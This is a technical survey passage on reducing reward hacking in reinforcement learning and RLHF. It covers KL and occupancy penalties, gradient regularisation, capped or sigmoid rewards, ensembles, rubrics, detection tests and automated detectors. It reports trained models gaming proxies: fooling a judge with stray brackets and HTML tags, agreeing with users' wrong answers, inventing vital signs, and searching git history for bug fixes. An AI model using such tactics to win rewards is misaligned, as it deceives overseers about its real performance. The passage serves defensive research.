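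The other change is to compare the situations policies reach, as well as the actions they choose in each one. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving a safe path at each step, and the trained policy has a 1 per cent chance. Their actions differ by only 0.014 nats per step, but over 200 steps the chance of leaving the path rises from 18 to 87 per cent. In the glucose simulator, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward.

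How often a policy reaches each situation has no simple formula, so ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization) trains a second network to distinguish the situations one policy reaches from those the other reaches, and estimates the divergence from that network's output. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

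| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL between actions | χ² between visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

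Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its reference. The usual KL penalty prevented this in every case, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators the policy performed about as well as it had at the start. The χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulators, but little of it in the pandemic simulator. For the language model, whose whole reply is one action, comparing visited situations is the same as comparing actions, and χ² was only slightly better than KL.

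These conditions are favourable because the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. In the glucose simulator, they also treated the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of treatment as the proxy, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues did.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under whichever of these rewards is least favourable to it. This turns out to be the policy that maximises

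r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

with the proxy gain again in standard deviations. Unlike the original penalty, this one subtracts the squared proxy gain from χ². A policy that moves away from the reference only as far as its proxy gain requires therefore pays nothing, and the penalty falls on the remaining movement.

Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's second network received too few training updates. Its estimates were therefore inaccurate, and the policy still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached, where the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits, and this improvement doesn't depend on the new objective.

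Both methods still require knowing r. Liu and colleagues searched for the r that gave the best worst-case return, and chose values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### Flatter rewards and moving references

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces distance from a reference policy with a different penalty. Its premise is that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in score. If the true reward changes smoothly, such a peak must be an error. The method therefore maximises

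expected reward − γ × ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards regions where the reward is flatter. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm calculates a second gradient at slightly altered weights. In one experiment this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

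The researchers compared this with the KL penalty and with reference resets, which keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare each answer with a reference answer. The table shows how often the trained model's answer was judged better.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
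| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size. In repeats of the 1.5B experiment with other reward models, its advantage was largest with the weaker ones, while resets did slightly better with the strongest.

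Resets worked much better for summarising Reddit posts, where a larger reward model was the judge. They raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent and of Qwen 0.5B from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent, but made no real difference to Qwen 1.5B.

These gains are surprising, because resets weaken the KL penalty. If each round of training reaches its exact solution, i rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/i. Five rounds at β = 50 would therefore leave the cleaning robot tipping out its dirt 98.9 per cent of the time, the same as one round at β = 10. But the researchers couldn't match the results of resetting by simply lowering β. The gradient shrank late in each round, and they attribute the benefit to this. Resets may therefore help by changing how training proceeds, but they don't limit how far the policy eventually moves.

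The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which fit language poorly. The researchers also acknowledge that a proxy can be both flat and wrong, in which case their penalty could encourage hacking. The faulty digit checker from earlier seems likely to have this problem, because it gives full reward to any answer whose last two digits are right.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee to reduce the wrong answers a checker accepts without also reducing correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right answer were wrong and the wrong one right, every prompt, reply and reward recorded during training would be the same. An update that made the wrong answer rarer in the first case would therefore make the right answer rarer in the second.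 A penalty may still work well in practice, but to guarantee an improvement the engineer needs more information about which answers are correct.

### Penalising only doubtful outputs

GARDO, a method from He et al., gets some of this information from other reward models. It trains image generators and applies the KL penalty only to images whose proxy score looks suspicious. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher in its batch under the proxy than under two auxiliary reward models. In practice, about 10 per cent of images receive the penalty. GARDO also resets the reference policy from time to time and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

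The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies, one for rendering text correctly and one for composing scenes as described. The table compares the proxy scores with HPSv3, a measure of human preference that the training didn't use.

| Training | Text proxy | HPSv3 after text training | Scene proxy | HPSv3 after scene training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
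| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the proxy scores of unpenalised training and avoided most of the loss in image quality. But on the scene task its HPSv3 score was below the original model's, so selective penalties didn't remove the trade-off. He and colleagues also report improvements on two other quality measures, but these are weaker evidence because the measures were the auxiliary models that chose which images to penalise. The method will also fail to penalise any hack that all three reward models score highly.

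### Choosing which outputs people should check

People are a more reliable source of information about errors, but their time is expensive. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) keep the KL-penalised objective and ask which outputs experts should label before training. If a judge overrates something the model rarely does, a sample of the model's ordinary outputs, the obvious choice for labelling, will probably miss it, just as fifty choices by the cleaning robot's reference policy would probably include no tipping.

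Dandapanthula and colleagues' method, envelope sampling, first trains a model against the uncorrected judge to find which outputs optimisation would favour. It then samples outputs from that model, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. Experts label these outputs, and the engineer corrects the judge and trains the original model against it. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that choosing outputs this way minimises an upper bound on the harm from the judge's remaining errors, assuming that the true reward and the corrected judge are both close to the original judge.

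In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge that scored the notes rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
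| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the hack, but the notes were barely better than the untrained model's. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled and scored the notes, which physicians would do in practice.

The second experiment used trivia questions to which the user had given a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time before optimisation and 37.7 per cent afterwards. With 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate was still above 33 per cent, but with 256 envelope labels it was 2.1 per cent. This is a simplified case, because the model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, but it does show that a small number of labels reduces errors much more when the labels cover what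 an optimised model would do.

### The cost of staying close

A penalty on distance from the reference policy also hinders useful learning. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. By the exact solution, a fully trained model would solve it 96 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 but only 13 per cent of the time with β = 0.2. The same figures would apply to an equally rare wrong answer that the checker marks as correct, so a penalty strong enough to keep that answer rare would also keep the correct one rare.

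He et al. measured how much the penalty reduced accuracy when they trained an image generator to draw a given number of objects. Accuracy was 77 per cent with no penalty, 56 per cent with β = 0.01 and 41 per cent with β = 0.04. The training images had one to nine objects, and when the generator was asked for ten, accuracy was 28 per cent without a penalty and 9 per cent with β = 0.04. GARDO matched the unpenalised accuracy in training and reached 38 per cent on ten objects.

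Whether the penalty is worth this drawback depends on how easily the model can get a high reward from the grader without solving the task. The gradient regularisation study trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The grader was either a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or a small language model. The table shows the share of test problems the trained models solved correctly.

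| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program graded the answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the larger model's. This helps explain why some recipes for reasoning models, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, drop the KL term when a program checks the answers. Their developers want the model to move far from its starting point and expect little reward hacking, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Kimi's developers kept the term to make training more stable.

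Training without a penalty can go wrong even with an accurate checker. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5B model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent over the same period.

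The greater danger is copying a recipe that has no KL term and using it with a grader that is easier to fool. On GSM8K, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the larger model's real accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent.

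## Putting a ceiling on learned reward scores

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the reference policy, but it doesn't limit how much reward the policy can get by doing so. When the reward comes from a reward model, an engineer can also limit the score, much as DQN clipped the rewards from Atari games. The simplest limit is a hard cap, while smoother functions flatten high scores gradually.

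### Why the highest scores deserve the least trust

If a reward model scores the preferred answer d points above the other, its training loss for that pair is −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the probability it gives to the choice people made. The loss is 0.007 for a gap of 5 points and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. Once the model confidently scores the preferred answer higher, the comparison hardly constrains how large the gap should be.

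The pairs also consist of ordinary outputs, so they determine scores only for similar answers. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the comparisons, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes over-optimisation as this shift. Even if the reward model underrated these unfamiliar answers as often as it overrated them, optimisation would favour the overrated ones.

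*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured where reward scores stop being reliable. Each score r was converted into σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer with score r_ref. This estimate tracked another language model's judgements up to about 0.8 and was less accurate above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference answer's, so a score can be unreliable without being extreme.

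### Four ways to transform a score

The table shows four transformations, with z = r − r_ref. The last three columns give the slope of each transformation, which is how much an extra point of score adds to the reward. The cap c lies between 0 and 5 points above the reference.

| Method | Reward used in training | 5 points below reference | At reference | 5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | (r − μ)/s | 1/s | 1/s | 1/s |
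| Hard cap | min(r, c) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(z) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Centred sigmoid | σ(z) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

These slopes affect the training algorithm's updates through the advantages, even though the algorithm doesn't differentiate the reward. Standardising, with mean μ and standard deviation s, makes an extra point of reward worth the same at every level, so it sets no ceiling. A hard cap removes all incentive to go above c. The log-sigmoid keeps nearly the full incentive to improve bad answers but very little to improve good ones. The centred sigmoid is flat at both ends, so it also gives little incentive to improve a very bad answer slightly.

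Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference answer, and they want training to multiply each answer's probability by its chance of being good. With a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies each probability by the exponential of the reward, up to a constant, so the reward must be the logarithm of the answer's chance of being good, log σ(r − r_ref).

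Suppose one answer has a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 per cent chance. Few readers would notice the difference between them, but training on raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second rather than the first by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies those odds by 1.01.

The reference score has to differ between prompts because only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 3 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that".

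The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model with a reward model of 220 million parameters. Subtracting a reference score from the reward and then applying a log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores at every KL divergence from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two habits that the reward model scored too highly: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

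### Fu and colleagues' experiments

Fu and colleagues call their centred sigmoid Preference as Reward. By default it averages σ(r − r_ref) over ten reference answers from the starting model, although using one reference answer worked about as well. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset, using a reward model that ordered about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

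With raw scores, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the model wrote about "VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the score had the same two effects.

The researchers also compared several S-shaped functions. Applying them to r − r_ref consistently gave higher win rates than applying them to r alone. The policy starts close to the reference answers, where a centred sigmoid is steepest, so it learns quickly at first. With a version shifted 3 points to the right, which has a slope of only 0.0004 at the reference, the policy learned more slowly and hacked the reward later in training.

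The next table shows results on two benchmarks after one pass through the data. The win rates are adjusted for answer length, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one running standard deviation from the mean | 0% | 1.26 |
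| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Reward model trained with an L2 penalty | 0% | 1.45 |
| Reward model with a separate length score | 0% | 1.36 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |

Clipping failed completely here, even though fixed ceilings helped. This is probably because the clipping limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose as the policy's scores increased.

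The main comparison used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. Squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 strengthens that penalty relative to the reward, which may explain some of the sigmoid's advantage. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at the same KL divergence, and their results suggest that the shape of the function matters too.

When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rates of min–max rescaling and weight averaging declined, while the centred sigmoid's stayed high. They then repeated their comparison of the sigmoid with raw scores on a dialogue dataset, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, training on raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and the sigmoid prevented this. For Qwen3-4B, training didn't collapse with either method, and the sigmoid had no clear benefit.

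The centred sigmoid barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so exactly when training stops matters less. An engineer who can measure quality often enough could get much of the same benefit by training on raw scores and stopping when quality peaks.

### Group normalisation can undo a soft ceiling

The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suggest that an important part of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilising the value network, which GRPO doesn't have.

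GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also contribute. Suppose seven answers score 5 points above the reference and an eighth scores 6 points above. The sigmoid reduces the gap to 0.004, but the division then gives the eighth answer an advantage of about 2.47, the same as without the sigmoid. A hard cap below 5 points would make all eight rewards equal, so the group would produce no update. An engineer who wants a soft ceiling to work under GRPO should therefore consider removing the division or scaling by the whole batch.

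### The cleaning robot with a ceiling of 12

A ceiling of 12 reduces the cleaning robot's reward for tipping out dirt from 100 to 12, the same as for breaking a vase. The table also includes a KL penalty with coefficient β.

| β | Clean carefully | Break a vase | Tip out dirt | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 6.33 |
| 10 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 1.3% | 6.98 |
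| 5 | 64.8% | 30.6% | 1.6% | 7.02 |
| 2 | 52.4% | 45.1% | 2.4% | 6.02 |
| 1 | 28.9% | 67.6% | 3.6% | 4.06 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 1.65 |

With β = 5, the robot's intended value is 7.02, higher than the reference policy's 6.33. Without the ceiling, the same penalty would leave it tipping almost every time, and its intended value would be about −5. The ceiling helps because, when rewards lie between 0 and B, training with the penalty can multiply an option's probability by at most exp(B/β). Here the limit is e^2.4, or about 11, so tipping stays rare. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL divergence is also bounded, by an amount proportional to B/β.

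The cap removes the extreme error but not the ordinary one. Vase-breaking and tipping tie for the highest reward, and the reference policy breaks vases 19 times as often as it tips. As β approaches zero, the robot therefore breaks a vase 95 per cent of the time.

A ceiling of 10 would do better because careful cleaning would then tie with the other two. With a very weak penalty, the robot would keep the reference policy's proportions and reach the earlier figure of 7.91. The reference policy's median reward is 10 and its 85th percentile is 12, so a seemingly small choice of ceiling determines whether the robot learns to break vases.

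The centred sigmoid never makes two different scores equal. If we treat the robot's points as reward-model scores and average over the reference policy's choices, tipping earns 0.995, breaking a vase 0.82 and careful cleaning 0.52. With a weak enough penalty, the robot would again always tip out its dirt.

### Bounded rewards that policies still hacked

A cap can also give ordinary errors in the reward more influence. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons that mostly favoured answers that followed instructions correctly, while the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting scores, with and without clipping the most extreme 20 per cent. Clipping worked well when 10 per cent of the comparisons favoured hedging, but was "disastrous" when 20 per cent did. They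 suggest that clipping cut the reward for correctness instead of the reward for hedging.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports another failure. A language-model judge compared two of the policy's solutions and gave 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. The policy learned to exploit this reward faster than it exploited the baseline, in which the judge assessed one solution at a time. Like the centred sigmoid, this reward is a bounded preference, but here each solution competes against another from the same improving policy. One of the two always wins, so the incentive to persuade the judge persists as the policy improves.

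Viswanathan and colleagues' own method groups answers with similar scores and rewards each answer by the rank of its group. It scores each answer four times with a random 2 per cent of the reward model's units switched off, to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount. An answer with an extreme score therefore earns only one rank more than answers in the group below.

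Across 24 settings and four reward models, grouped scores gave better results than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in ten settings, and worse results by that margin in none. With one reward model, however, average accuracy on MATH problems fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one of the three runs failed. The drop was within one standard deviation only because the failed run made the standard deviation very large. With another reward model, accuracy was 47.2 per cent before training, 20.8 per cent after training on raw scores and 45.1 per cent after training on grouped scores, so grouping prevented most of the damage but did not improve on the original model.

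### Changing the reward model itself

Engineers can also try to make the reward model less exploitable while training it. The L2 penalty in Fu and colleagues' comparison discourages large values, but the policy trained on the resulting reward model never beat the starting model. Shrinking scores doesn't help if the wrong answers still score highest. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) instead build each score from a small number of non-negative factors, to reduce the influence of cues such as length. They report substantially less over-optimisation.

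An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that if one wrongly gives an answer a high score, the others won't. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that this reduces reward hacking if the models' errors are unbiased. If the models share the same flawed preferences, averaging their scores preserves the flaw. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust when their members are pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning, though all members still share some failures.

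Making copies of one model by randomly switching off units takes less compute, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that averaging the scores from four such copies did not improve results on a reward-model benchmark. Fu and colleagues' weight-averaged model did much better in training, perhaps because the five models it combined had different random seeds and learning rates.

A pessimistic score is lower where the reward model is uncertain. One version takes the lowest score in the ensemble:

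r⁻ = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_L)

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this idea to training directly on preferences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling by choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. It proves that the gap between the chosen answer and the best available one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves the gap.

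Such guarantees cover errors that come from having too little data. If people consistently prefer confident wrong answers, more comparisons reduce the model's uncertainty about a wrong score. Disagreement within an ensemble may also be a poor predictor of errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing new comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

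### Does a cap discard real differences?

A ceiling gives excellent answers the same score as good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that distinctions among the best answers matter most. They assume that the quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy scores have the same spread but may rank the answers wrongly. A KL-penalised policy weights each answer by exp(proxy score/β), so when β is 0.1, the answers with the top tenth of proxy scores get 63 per cent of the weight.

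Their model can also illustrate the drawback of a cap. Suppose an engineer caps scores at the 90th percentile and makes the KL penalty very weak, so the policy chooses evenly among the top-scoring tenth of outputs.

| How the proxy scores the top tenth | Average quality without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| In the right order | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| In reverse order | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The worst 1% of answers score highest | 0 | 0.86 |

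The cap loses little when the proxy is right and prevents a disaster when worthless answers have the highest scores.

Score differences among excellent answers may also be spurious. Viswanathan and colleagues tested Skywork V1, a popular reward model, on answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

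Wang, Lin and colleagues show that discarding differences between scores can be right even when the scores are accurate. If rewards must lie between 0 and B and the policy is trained with a KL penalty of weight β, the best reward for the user is B for answers above a threshold and 0 for answers below it. The threshold equals the average quality of the trained policy's answers. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.73 when B/β is 2 and 0.92 when B/β is 5. A larger B/β lets the policy change more in training, but it also requires a reward model that can identify a smaller group of top answers. When B/β is 5, the model must identify the top 8 per cent, although it needn't rank them. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that accuracy near the top matters.

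Zhang and colleagues tried to improve that accuracy with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing strong answers from other models. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the initial rubrics, beat a stronger version of itself on 31.3 per cent of general prompts. Refining the rubrics raised this to 33.5 per cent with one pair of good answers, 36.8 per cent with one pair of excellent answers, and 39.7 per cent with four varied pairs of excellent answers. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the gain shows closer agreement with GPT-4.1, but not necessarily with people.

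Rubric scores have a built-in ceiling, because an answer that meets every criterion can't score any higher. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves, since there are more groups in which all the answers get the same score and produce no update. It proposes training a rubric generator alongside the policy. Each new rubric is also a new proxy, so an engineer who updates rubrics during training has to keep checking what the rubrics reward.

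## Testing whether a stable run hides a misspecified reward

Normalisers, caps and penalties can all make training stable without making the reward more accurate. An engineer can test a stable run by measuring performance on the intended objective and by relaxing the intervention. The run hides a misspecified reward if that performance does not improve while the training curve improves or settles, or if the fault returns once the intervention is relaxed.

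The cleaning robot with a KL penalty of β = 50 could easily pass the first test, because a small sample might not show the difference between its intended value of 5.96 and the reference policy's 6.33. Halving β exposes the fault, because the robot then tips out its dirt 28 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent. Its intended value falls to 3.51, although its average proxy reward more than doubles.

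Almost every proxy reward can be hacked, so relaxing an intervention far enough will nearly always expose a flaw in the reward. The test is useful because it shows how far the engineer can relax the intervention before performance on the intended objective starts to fall.

### Five tests in order

| Test | Warning sign | Likely fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log raw and transformed rewards side by side | Raw reward jumps while transformed reward stays level | An exploit that rescaling or capping makes hard to see | Almost none |
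| Record the share of rewards at the clip or cap | The share rises during training | The policy is seeking out capped events, which may be errors | Almost none |
| Score samples by a measure not used in training | Training reward rises but this score stalls or falls | The reward disagrees with the goal | Human labels or a second judge |
| Repeat the run with a weaker penalty, a larger network or more steps | The independent score falls | The penalty or the policy's limited ability was holding back a hack | Up to a full run for each change |
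| Read the highest-scoring samples | High scores for work nobody wanted | A specific loophole | Hours of skilled reading |

The transformed reward can also rise while the raw reward falls. This means the transformation has changed which behaviour earns more reward, as when clipping made two gains of 1 outweigh a loss of 100. For coding agents, counting suspicious commands is an equally easy check. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes bug-fixing tasks whose files still included the later commits that fixed the bugs. The model's developers counted phrases such as "git log --all" in its transcripts to track attempts to look up the answers.

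The share of capped rewards is harder to interpret. With a ceiling of 12, the cleaning robot's reference policy earns the maximum on 20 per cent of its choices, and the policy trained with β = 1 earns it on 71 per cent. The average capped reward rises from 8.4 to 11.4, while the intended value falls from 6.33 to 4.06. With a ceiling of 10, however, careful cleaning also earns the maximum, so a rising share could mean that the robot is working well, and the engineer has to check which events reach the cap.

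An independent score is more informative, but one early check isn't enough. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a reward a known fault to measure when hacking began. They trained Qwen3-4B on a language-model judge's scores, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. They used the score without the bonus as the independent measure. They counted hacking as having started once both the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature had passed a threshold.

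Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478, so a check at step 60 would have found none. It tended to start sooner in runs where the feature already correlated with good answers early in training, and those are also the runs where a designer would be least likely to suspect it.

The test works only if the independent measure does not share the reward's fault. After training on instruction-following with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. But the bonus raised its score from 8.5 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the hacked answers suited that evaluator's preferences.

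Repeating the run usually takes more compute than any other test, although continuing from a late checkpoint takes less than starting again. A smaller model is a poor substitute, because small networks in Pan and colleagues' simulators behaved acceptably under rewards that larger ones exploited. If weakening the penalty lowers the independent score, the penalty was restraining a hack. If the score falls with a larger network or more training steps at the same penalty, the original policy had probably not yet learned the hack. These runs need a sealed environment because they are meant to bring out behaviour that the original settings suppressed.

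Testing the model as it was before reinforcement learning helps show whether that training caused the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In each pair, the model trained with reinforcement learning exploited the tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often.

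Reading transcripts comes last because the repeated runs supply the most revealing samples. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists warning signs in coding transcripts, including reasoning about whether the grader will replace a test file and searching a project's history for the change that fixed the bug. The judge's instructions in *FrogNano* (2026) guard against false accusations. Under them, reading commits from before the task's starting point counts as normal debugging, because only later commits can leak the fix. Editing a test file that the grader will overwrite may show intent, but it can't change the score.

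Reading an agent's reasoning can also reveal good scores earned by accident. One test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) checks whether an agent allows itself to be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the maximum safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect.

### How well automatic detection works

Reading every transcript is impractical, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In 2022, Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, a benchmark for testing automated detectors, from policies trained in their traffic and COVID simulators. Each detector gets a trusted policy with acceptable but not outstanding performance, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic.

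Their detectors run the unknown policy and measure how far its action probabilities differ from the trusted policy's in the situations it reaches. They measure this difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and take either its mean or its range over a run. The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one (50 per cent for guessing).

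| Task | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong concept | 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

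Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. The samples are also small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so reversing the order of one pair would move the AUROC by nearly 5 points. Distance from a trusted policy is a limited signal because a policy can differ by being better. These detectors would probably be weakest after training with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its reference even when it exploits the reward.

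Detectors in 2026 mostly read what a language model wrote and did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 5,021 examples from six public datasets and asked how likely each example was to be reward hacking. The models' AUROC ranged from 81.7 to 96.2 per cent. The two best models with full results were about 93 per cent accurate, but the weakest model wrongly flagged 35 per cent of honest examples.

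The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long sessions with software tools than on the rest. These two datasets most resemble agents' real work. They also differ from the others in their tasks and labelling, so length alone may not explain the drop.

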